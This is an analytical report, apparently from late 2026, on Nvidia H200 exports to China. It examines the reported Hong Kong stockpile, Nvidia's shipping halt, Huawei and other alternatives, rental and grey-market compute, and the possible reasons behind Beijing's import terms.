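A stock of this size would be consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia valued its total inventory at $31.6 billion on July 26. Companies record inventory at cost, and Nvidia spends about a quarter of its revenue on making its products. If the H200 is typical, each one costs about $6,750 to make, and 500,000 of them would be recorded at $3.4 billion, or 11% of the total.

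The same accounts show that Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its financial year, from late January to late July, for H200s it had made or committed to buy, because demand had "diminished". At $6,750 each, that would cover only about 60,000 chips. A company writes down its stock when it no longer expects to recover the cost, so Nvidia evidently still expected to sell most of its H200s, or else it had far fewer than the newspapers reported. The first explanation is quite possible, because data centres in other countries still use the chip and Nvidia could have sold it to them well above cost.

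### How could so many have arrived since July?

If Kessler was right that very few H200s had reached Hong Kong by July 14, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in the 16 weeks before Reuters published its story, at a rate of more than 5,000 a day.

The chips would have been easy enough to move. As complete eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, they would weigh less than 10,000 tonnes, which is less than Hong Kong's airport handles on an average day. The figure is harder to reconcile with the American requirements. The 25% duty for passing through the United States would be about $4 billion on chips worth $16.2 billion. Customs might accept a lower value based on what the chips cost to make, but the duty would still be about $1 billion.

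Whoever sent the chips to Hong Kong would have paid that non-refundable duty before knowing whether Beijing would allow them into the mainland. Nvidia's published results might not show the payment, since companies usually include import duties in the value of their inventory until they sell it.

The shipments would also have needed licences for 600,000 chips, the full allowances of eight buyers at 75,000 each or six at 100,000. Washington had approved enough buyers by May, but in its report for the July quarter Nvidia still described its licences as covering "small amounts of H200 products", a phrase it had first used in February. If that description was accurate, the licences could not have covered a stockpile of this size, though Nvidia may have kept the old wording after receiving larger licences.

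Nvidia may have moved the chips anyway because it took the first approvals in August as a sign that larger ones would follow. Stock in Hong Kong would have let it deliver within days. Alternatively, Reuters' sources may have been counting every H200 set aside for Chinese customers and been imprecise about where the chips were. Some of the chips could have been in Taiwan or the United States, where they would not need a licence for China until they left.

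Smuggling is a poor explanation for most of the stockpile. Smugglers would have had to obtain 600,000 chips without Nvidia noticing, and they would have no reason to wait for Beijing's approval.

The reported size of Nvidia's H200 stock is more credible than its reported location. Reuters reported that Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in December 2025, the Financial Times reported 500,000 in August, and Reuters reported 600,000 in November. All three figures came from unnamed sources, but they are close enough to suggest that Nvidia built up several hundred thousand chips it could not deliver.

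The figures still don't form a consistent series, possibly because the two newspapers were counting different things. If the August and November figures describe the same stock, the stock grew by 100,000 chips while Nvidia was selling up to 89,000. Nvidia would have needed to add between 100,000 and 190,000 new chips in less than three months. It announced in March that it was restarting production, and a chip of this kind takes several months to make, so some could have been ready by the autumn. But the charge for unwanted H200s suggests that Nvidia had scaled back its plans by July.

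### Is anyone using H200s in Hong Kong?

None of the reports describes an H200 running in a Hong Kong data centre, and Reuters wrote only about storage. If the owners of the stored chips were waiting to send them to the mainland, they had not accepted Hong Kong as the final destination.

Hong Kong's data centres also did not have enough electricity to run 600,000 H200s in 2026, so most of those chips must have been idle if they were there at all.

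A few thousand chips in leased space would be much harder to notice. Nvidia apparently sold 40,000 to 60,000 chips that did not reach the mainland in the reported lots, and ByteDance or Tencent could have installed some of them in Hong Kong without disclosing it. Neither company has confirmed a delivery on the mainland either. The sales figures do not show that they installed any in Hong Kong, because the chips could have been with distributors or in transit.

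### Nvidia stops shipping

"We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," Kress said on Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, according to AsiaOne. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January again excluded Chinese data-centre computing, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The exclusion means little by itself, since Nvidia had done the same in August and then made $2.4 billion of such sales. Kress's statement is more informative because it describes what Nvidia was doing at the time.

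She had been in charge for only days. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China, resigned the week before the call.

The new leadership may have decided that the trade was no longer worth the political risk. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that, on the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the board's first chair, on the "national security dynamics" that were changing Nvidia's market. The Chinese business outlet Caixin described the new management as clearly more cautious about China. It also reported that Huang had offered to return and that the new chair had turned him down, so he is unlikely to come back soon and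 restore his earlier policy.

Washington issued its rule on remote access the day before the call, and the headline of Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) placed the two events side by side. The rule targeted data centres in third countries and did not cancel the H200 licences, so it does not directly explain the halt. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, treated the US approval as still in force.

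The rule could have mattered indirectly. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News. At the October quarter's rate, H200 sales would bring in less than $10 billion a year. Nvidia therefore had much more to gain from good relations with the officials who would apply the new rule than from selling the H200, though this is a guess about its motives.

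Beijing's limits are a simpler explanation. Technopolis News wrote that China had been refusing most H200 deliveries before the halt, and Reuters' sources said on November 6 that Beijing had not approved large-volume imports. If the first buyers had received their chips and the NDRC was not approving more, Nvidia would have had few orders left to fill. Kress's words are consistent with Nvidia either running out of approved customers or deciding to turn them away.

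Cost is less likely to have been the reason. Nvidia would still keep at least half the price of a $27,000 chip as profit after a manufacturing cost of $6,750 and a duty of up to $6,750. The H200's margin may be thinner than the company's average, but Nvidia had accepted these terms for months and had already made the chips.

Beijing's limits and the change of leadership probably both contributed. Sales were still rising in the quarter to October, which suggests that approvals had not stopped by then. The timing also closely matches Huang's departure. But a company with plenty of approved orders would have found it harder to withdraw.

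The halt leaves the chips in Hong Kong without an obvious destination. If Nvidia owns them, it could sell them to data centres outside China, but it would have to comply with the export rules for each new destination and would not recover any duty it had paid in the United States. If Chinese companies or their suppliers own some, those chips could still enter the mainland without a new shipment from Nvidia, as long as the NDRC approves them and their US licences cover the buyer.

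## What can Chinese companies use instead of the H200?

Chinese companies that cannot get H200s can buy Huawei's Ascend chips, order weaker Nvidia cards, rent computing power abroad or pay several times the official price on the unofficial market. Renting was probably the largest source in 2026, until the US restricted it in November. Huawei's chips already run finished models for many users, but developers still prefer Nvidia's for training, which is reportedly the purpose for which Beijing allowed H200 imports.

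Researchers often compare sources of computing power in "H100-equivalents", multiples of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent despite having more memory. The measure leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it tends to overstate what Chinese chips can do in practice.

### Huawei's chips against the H200

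Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The Ascend 950PR followed in early 2026, and a second version of the 950, the 950DT, is due in the last quarter of the year. Most of the figures below come from the research group Epoch AI or follow from its estimates.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power per installed chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 1.3 kW |
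| Ascend 910C | About 1,500 trillion | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s | About 1.5 kW |
| Ascend 950PR | About 1,000 trillion | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | No estimate |
| Ascend 950DT | About 1,000 trillion | Up to 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s | About 1.8 kW |

The 950 is newer than the 910C but slower at 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei built it from much smaller pieces of silicon, probably because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make small ones with fewer defects. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the larger pieces in the 910C. The 950 can do 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, which the H200 can't, and some developers run finished models with 4-bit numbers.

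The power figures are the least reliable in the table because nobody has measured the power used per chip. They are based on estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate each building's power from the cooling equipment on its roof. They then estimated how many chips would fill the racks, and dividing the power by that number gives power per chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts for about 113,000 chips, and the 950DT figure comes from its forecast for a building due in 2028.

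By these numbers, the 910C uses about 1.5 times as much electricity as the H200 for the same arithmetic, and the 950DT uses nearly three times as much. That would be a serious problem in Hong Kong, but it matters less on the mainland, where electricity is abundant.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, and say it is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. One company that used its full US-licensed allowance of 75,000 or 100,000 H200s would have had about as much computing power.

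### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects the same number. Together the chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received by August provide computing power equal to about 2% of Huawei's output for the year. The 200,000 that Beijing reportedly considered as an upper limit would equal 23%, and the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong would equal 68%. Beijing was therefore holding back as much computing power in Hong Kong as Huawei, China's largest chipmaker, would produce in about eight months.

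Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Fast AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese-made HBM, 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled more recently.

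The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use slower, cheaper memory instead of HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei might produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, hardly more than it makes now.

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they and Huawei need HBM from the same few Chinese factories, so when one firm makes more chips, the others can make somewhat fewer. Huawei also keeps some of its chips for itself, including those at Horinger. A company like ByteDance can't count on buying as many chips as it wants, whatever it is willing to pay.

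### Why inference moves to Chinese chips first

Huawei designed half of its 2026 chip output for inference, in which a trained model answers questions. The model first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed. Huawei's 950PR chip is meant for the first stage, where its slow memory matters less, while the 950DT has faster memory and suits the second.

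The same division of work makes sense on price. No official price for the 950DT is available, but Epoch AI thinks $20,000 is a reasonable assumption. At that price, the 950DT would provide about 12% more memory bandwidth per dollar than a $27,000 H200, while the H200 would provide about 45% more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. A company that uses its chips mostly to generate text could get as much for its money from the Huawei chip if its software ran equally efficiently on both.

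According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia. By December 2026, the company said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for another model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

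CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips generally as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". An inference operator can adapt one model to a new chip and then use it for months, but a training team changes its model and methods all the time, and each change can expose a new fault.

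Chinese developers can still train on domestic chips if they accept higher costs and delays. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese developers would not need the H200 to train large models, though it would make training more convenient.

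Huawei also has one strength in training, which is connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips that can all exchange data at full speed, while a standard H200 server links only eight and uses a slower network to reach chips in other servers. A newer Huawei system will connect 8,192, though not all at full speed. Epoch AI considers connecting chips Huawei's most competitive area, but doesn't think there is enough evidence from real workloads to say that it makes up for the weaker chips.

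### The rush for the RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia also sells China a weaker product that complies with US export limits, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. In October 2026 two people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards at about $11,400 each, for a total of more than $35 billion (BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)). Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million.

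The RTX Pro 5500 is a card for powerful desktop computers. It has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). Two cards could hold the 70-billion-parameter model that also fits on two H200s, but they would produce answers more slowly because they use a slower type of memory. They are much less useful for training because Nvidia's workstation cards generally exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots, which are far slower than the links inside an H200 server.

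According to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), Chinese companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference. The cards would therefore compete more directly with Huawei's chips than with the H200.

Buyers will get far fewer cards than they ordered. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and one source said Nvidia could make no more than three million cards for all markets in 2027. By November, Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of their orders, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). The 1% and 5% to 10% estimates may cover different periods, since Nvidia planned to send samples in December and start commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027.

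Some of the demand may not be real either, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. A disclosure by Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, is better evidence of a firm purchase. Tansun said on October 13 that it had agreed to buy 20,000 cards. It warned investors that shortages and foreign technology controls could delay or reduce the delivery.

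Even so, buyers' attitudes had changed a great deal in a year. When Nvidia began shipping the similar RTX 6000D in September 2025, large Chinese companies thought it too expensive for what it did. The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* contrasted the weak demand with forecasts by JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley of 1.5 million and 2 million cards. Nvidia later discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has since reportedly doubled. The new card performs about as well as the old one, so the rush reflects the growing scarcity of computing power more than the card itself.

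It is unclear whether Beijing will let the cards in. In describing the orders, Kwon discussed US rules and Nvidia's production limits but did not mention Chinese approval, and officials have not said whether the card needs it. The precedent is the RTX Pro 6000D. China's internet regulator made companies cancel their orders for that card in September 2025, according to Bloomberg.

The size of these orders is only weak evidence that the companies expect different treatment, because they also ordered two million H200s before Beijing had approved any. An order that needs no advance payment costs the buyer little if the regulator later objects.

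### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without import approval from Beijing because it isn't importing a chip, although the rules on exporting data still apply. Until November 2026, renting also gave it access to better chips than the H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, found solid evidence that Chinese firms were using data centres in third countries, and wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips they used remotely.

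The best available estimate, from an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, is that China has access to about one million H100-equivalents of computing power through foreign cloud services in 2026, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article. That is more than Huawei's estimated output for the year and about a fifth of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power that the study estimated China has available in total.

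The institute expected renting to grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which would have supplied more than 40% of China's total growth. It wants the US to restrict renting, so it has a reason to stress its scale. Its figures are also hard to check because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

A single deal could have provided more computing power than all the H200s Beijing let in. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report it could not verify. Cottier and Bye rate a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so the deal was equivalent to some 90,000 H200s, or nine of the lots that Beijing admitted. But most of that computing power was not yet in place, since Aolani said it was operating about $100 million worth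 of hardware and the full deal would have required more than $2.5 billion worth.

Nvidia was already limiting overseas cloud GPU rentals to Chinese customers before the US government acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that the company had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. A week later, the US issued its rule requiring a licence for large data centres serving Chinese companies. On November 23, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian organisations, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers.

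Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips quickly fell in response, and the owners of Asian data centres began looking for American customers, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*. That suggests Chinese customers had made up much of the demand, or at least that the owners thought so.

How much computing power China loses depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) that American computing power in 2027 would be six times China's without firm enforcement and twelve times with it. For the higher estimate, the firm also assumes that Washington stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, so the loss of rented chips explains only part of the difference. The firm thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between these two scenarios is more likely.

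### What people pay on the unofficial market

By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, according to AsiaOne.

Six million yuan is about $840,000, or $105,000 for each H200 and its share of the server. That is nearly four times the $27,000 that Reuters reported as the official price of the chip alone. If Huawei's 950DT sells for $20,000 and does half as much arithmetic as an H200, someone who buys H200s at the unofficial price spends more than two and a half times as much for the same computing speed.

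Either such buyers put a high value on Nvidia's software and reliability, or they can't get enough Huawei chips. Both are probably true.

One published price is lower. On October 21, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an announced a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $61,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan. The price is for separate cards that plug into an ordinary server, so it excludes the server and the fast links between chips, but those are unlikely to account for the whole difference. In its announcement, the university did not confirm that the cards had arrived or explain where they came from.

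The 6 million yuan figure was an asking price from a single source, and nobody has confirmed a sale. It is good evidence that some buyers were short of H200s, but only weak evidence of how many they would buy. In a market this small, a few desperate customers can raise the price a lot. The price would probably fall steeply if Beijing let in even a fraction of the chips in Hong Kong.

### The $295 billion plan for domestic data centres

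In June 2026 Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for AI data centres in China, according to The Next Web. Its brief mention of the plan does not include a timetable, the state's share of the funding, or which chips the data centres would have to use.

A reported order of November 2025 barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. If the order still holds and the plan involves state money, the H200 would be excluded from anything the plan funds. Private companies could still install H200s in data centres they funded themselves, with import approval.

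Huawei might struggle to supply a programme of that size. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, $295 billion would pay for about 3.7 million. The site's planned building for Ascend 950s costs more per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the money would pay for about 2.1 million. Filling the data centres would take Huawei's entire output for two and a half to four years at the 2026 rate. Other Chinese chipmakers could supply some of the difference, but they depend on the same scarce memory.

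## Which explanation of Beijing's terms fits the evidence best?

Protecting the market for Chinese chips explains the limits on H200 imports better than any other single aim, and a shortage of chips for training AI models explains why Beijing allowed any. Distrust of American hardware seems to have affected who may use the chips and with what data. The timing gives little support to the idea that Beijing held the chips back to bargain with Washington. There is also no good evidence that officials chose Hong Kong because it lacked the electricity to run them.

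Chinese officials have not publicly explained the terms. They answer reporters' questions about chips by talking about American policy. On November 12, 2026, for example, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that the United States "should stop fabricating the Chinese spy narratives" to justify "technology blockades" (Ng, 2026, *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*). Outsiders have to infer the government's motives from its actions and from what unnamed sources told the press. The five main explanations predict somewhat different behaviour.

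| If Beijing mainly wanted to... | ...it would probably |
| --- | --- |
| Protect sales of Chinese chips | Refuse H200s for any work Chinese chips can do, and refuse other foreign chips for that work too |
| Keep its leading AI developers competitive | Admit H200s for training, give them to a few developers, and admit enough to make a difference |
| Keep out hardware it distrusts | Refuse the chips wherever a leak or shutdown would do harm, however short of chips companies were |
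| Bargain with Washington | Tighten before meetings between Trump and Xi, and loosen as part of a deal |
| Settle a dispute between agencies, or run a trial | Admit small lots on mixed terms that it could change without publishing anything |

### Protecting the market for Chinese chips

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the bluntest version at his Senate hearing on April 22, saying Beijing had not let companies buy the H200 "because they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard. The Next Web dated the remark to May, but a letter that Senator Chris Coons's office (2026) published on May 5 places the hearing in April. Lutnick also said his understanding was that China's cloud companies wanted the chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. He had a reason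 to stress Beijing's refusal, since critics in Congress worried that the sales would help China's military, and the policy was easier to defend when no chips had been sold.

Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher who doesn't share that motive, reached a similar view. In November, Technopolis News paraphrased him as saying that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

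David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said much the same in December 2025, days after Trump offered the chip. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. That month the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that also favoured selling, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that Beijing preferred domestic chips even if they lagged behind, and that the earlier American ban had done "exactly what China wanted". *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise described informal guidance meant to turn buyers away from the H200.

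Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sacks was citing news reports and the others were also judging Beijing from outside. The Financial Times' account carries more weight because its two sources knew about the deliveries. According to that account, the reason for keeping most of the hardware outside the mainland was to support domestic chipmakers. A Thai wire summary on the news site RYT9 repeated that reason and described the Hong Kong instruction as advice.

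Chinese state media have openly argued for protecting domestic chipmakers. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach reviewed authoritative Chinese commentary on whether to buy the H200 and found one argument for buying, speed, and several against. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, wrote that Chinese technology was moving beyond its role as an emergency substitute and that domestic AI chips had entered official procurement lists. A *People's Daily* interview called for breakthroughs in chip design, manufacturing and software instead of reliance on imports. Wang and Delach also put Beijing's subsidies for chipmaking at up to $70 billion, which gives the government a clear interest in securing buyers for domestic chips.

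Thirteen executives from leading Chinese semiconductor companies have also committed to 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, up from 33% in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*. Chinese companies took 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia still had 55%.

The Institute for Progress doubts that imports would take many sales from Chinese firms. Its paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, blocking the H200 doesn't help it sell more this year.

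That is a good objection to the simplest version of the protection argument, but Beijing may be thinking about later years. Goldman Sachs expects the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon to increase its AI chip shipments from 143,000 to 2.1 million by 2030, according to The Deep Dive. Investors will fund that expansion only if they expect enough customers. Companies that can easily get H200s are also less patient with faults in Chinese software, and their engineers do less to fix them. MERICS observed that Chinese chipmakers were already benefiting from the general uncertainty, as smaller companies with modest needs moved to domestic suppliers. If so, unpredictable approvals would protect those suppliers even without a ban.

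The training term is harder to explain. In the July 2025 *People's Daily* interview, the speaker warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. When engineers design and train a model, they write much of the software that ties them to a chip. A government that mainly feared this dependence would keep the H200 out of training first. Beijing's reported terms instead admit the chip for training and favour Chinese processors for inference. They protect the sales that Chinese chipmakers can win now but leave Nvidia's software in place for training, where it matters most. Beijing must have another aim that limits how far it protects Chinese chipmakers.

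### Does keeping chips in Hong Kong protect Chinese chipmakers?

Keeping the H200s outside the mainland's customs border protects Chinese chipmakers only if the chips sit idle or do work that Chinese chips would not have done. ByteDance cares about how much computing it can get, and engineers in Beijing can use a server in Hong Kong over a network. The 65,000 to 90,000 H200s it would have left after one lot roughly match the 8-bit computing power of 130,000 to 180,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. If ByteDance ran them in Hong Kong to serve mainland users, it could buy that many fewer chips from Huawei.

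China's data-export rules make it awkward to process mainland users' private information in Hong Kong, so much of the inference for those users would stay on the mainland. H200s in Hong Kong would probably train models on public text or serve customers abroad. Those uses would take few sales from Huawei, because developers still prefer Nvidia for training and Huawei has a weaker position with customers outside China.

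The Hong Kong condition can therefore protect Chinese chipmakers somewhat even if every H200 in the city is running. It would protect them more if the chips were off, which is why the city's power supply has attracted suspicion.

### The graphics-card orders

The RTX Pro 5500 is hard to explain under the protection theory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of these weaker Nvidia cards, mainly for inference, which Beijing is said to want done on Chinese processors. If Beijing's main aim was to protect the market for Chinese inference chips, these cards threaten it more directly than the H200 does.

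Still, orders for the cards don't show that any were imported, and Beijing had no urgent need to object while few of them existed. In September 2025 it did stop companies from buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D.

The orders mostly show what the companies want. Beijing's treatment of the cards when they arrive will be better evidence of its aims. If it admits everything Nvidia can supply, the protection theory will be hard to defend. A repeat of the 2025 order would strengthen that theory a good deal.

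### Keeping Chinese developers in the race

The Financial Times reported in August that regulators were easing their restrictions so leading developers could keep training advanced models. According to The Straits Times, two sources told The Information in July that soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade the authorities to allow some purchases. Only these explanations come from people who claimed direct knowledge of the easing.

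Some named Chinese experts agree. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap soon. Feng reported that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told Ng that China could not match Nvidia, TSMC or the memory maker SK Hynix in the short term, however determined it was.

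The most telling evidence comes from Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in an interview that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, MERICS reports. He would be expected to argue for keeping the H200 out, because his members lose sales when customers buy from Nvidia. Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at MERICS, said the approvals were, for China, "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions".

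State media have been less consistent. According to Wang and Delach, the speaker in a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview conceded that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not train models with trillions of parameters. They name the H200, but the speaker almost certainly meant the H20, since Washington did not offer the H200 until that December. In March 2026, an analyst in the state-run *Global Times* said that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. That claim was convenient while Beijing was refusing the H200, and it doesn't fit well with companies having ordered two million of them.

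The choice of recipients supports this explanation. ByteDance and Tencent develop large models, as do Alibaba and DeepSeek, two companies that officials told about the July plan. The training term also fits, but the quantity is harder to explain.

A batch of 10,000 H200s is useful but small. DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it released in December 2024, on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. Ten thousand H200s could supply that many chip-hours in 12 days. But by 2026 American developers were building much larger systems. The Straits Times noted that one data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, so together they would provide as much computing power as 100 of the batches Beijing approved.

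Chinese developers also had other sources of computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that they rented the equivalent of about a million H200s abroad, so the first 20,000 chips added about 2% to that. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Blackwell chips that Washington does not allow into China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

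Beijing may have thought small lots were enough because companies could rent the rest. It could also have wanted some chips on the mainland in case Washington restricted renting, as it did in November. But a company can use an H200 on the mainland to train models on data that cannot leave China, which it cannot do with a chip rented in Malaysia. The July terms reportedly ruled out sensitive data, which would remove much of that advantage.

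If officials were matching imports to developers' needs, the November restrictions on renting chips abroad should lead them to approve more H200s. Supply nearby is ample, if Reuters' sources are right about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Beijing instead keeps the lots at 10,000 while its developers lose access to chips abroad, competitiveness was probably the lesser concern.

### Distrust of American hardware

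Chinese officials have publicly raised this concern, though about a different chip. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, Wang and Delach write. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider read data from a device, track it or shut it down. The regulator demanded an explanation under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. The following month *People's Daily* asked how China could trust the company without convincing proof.

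The arrangements for the H200 also gave Beijing reason to worry that the chips could be tampered with during their detour through the United States. Another worry was optional Nvidia software that checks a chip's location, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

The software estimates a chip's location partly by timing how long the machine holding it takes to reply to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take less than a millisecond there and back, the machine must be less than 100 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because congestion can also delay replies from nearby machines. Nvidia presented the software as a tool for managing data centres, and customers do not have to use it. A Chinese security official could still ask what Nvidia might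 add to the software if Washington made it compulsory.

Even so, a security ban doesn't fit well with what Beijing did. The chips it admitted went to two companies that handle the messages, payments and videos of hundreds of millions of people. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* noted that officials allowed exceptions in January for research with universities. Universities do some of China's most sensitive research, and Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for aerospace and defence work, openly named a supplier for two H200 cards in October.

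Other Nvidia chips are also widely used in China. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors, from the wealthy coast to remote western provinces, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Beijing may not have known about all of them. But if it thought these processors were a serious danger, it would have had reason to act against such projects before worrying about a few batches for ByteDance.

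Moving an H200 to Hong Kong would not solve the problem either, because a chip with a backdoor could leak a company's model from there as easily as from Beijing.

Security concerns do explain some of the more detailed terms. The reported exclusion of military and state buyers and the limit to public data both reduce the harm a compromised chip could do. A government concerned only with Huawei's sales would have little reason to impose them, because Huawei loses as much business when a state bank buys H200s as when a private company buys the same number.

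When Chinese commentators say that American chips cannot be trusted, they also mean that Washington may stop selling them. It halted H20 exports without warning in April 2025, leaving companies that had planned around the chip exposed. In December 2025, *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Centre for American Studies at Fudan University and advises the foreign ministry, told Ng that "the US cannot be relied upon".

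Fear of a cut-off is a good reason to develop Chinese chips, and it overlaps with the case for protection, but it is a weak reason for leaving existing H200s at the border. An installed chip keeps working after Washington cancels the licence, although repairs may become difficult, so a buyer who expects a cut-off should buy as many as possible while sales are allowed. Chinese firms did this with foreign memory in 2024.

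### Bargaining with Washington

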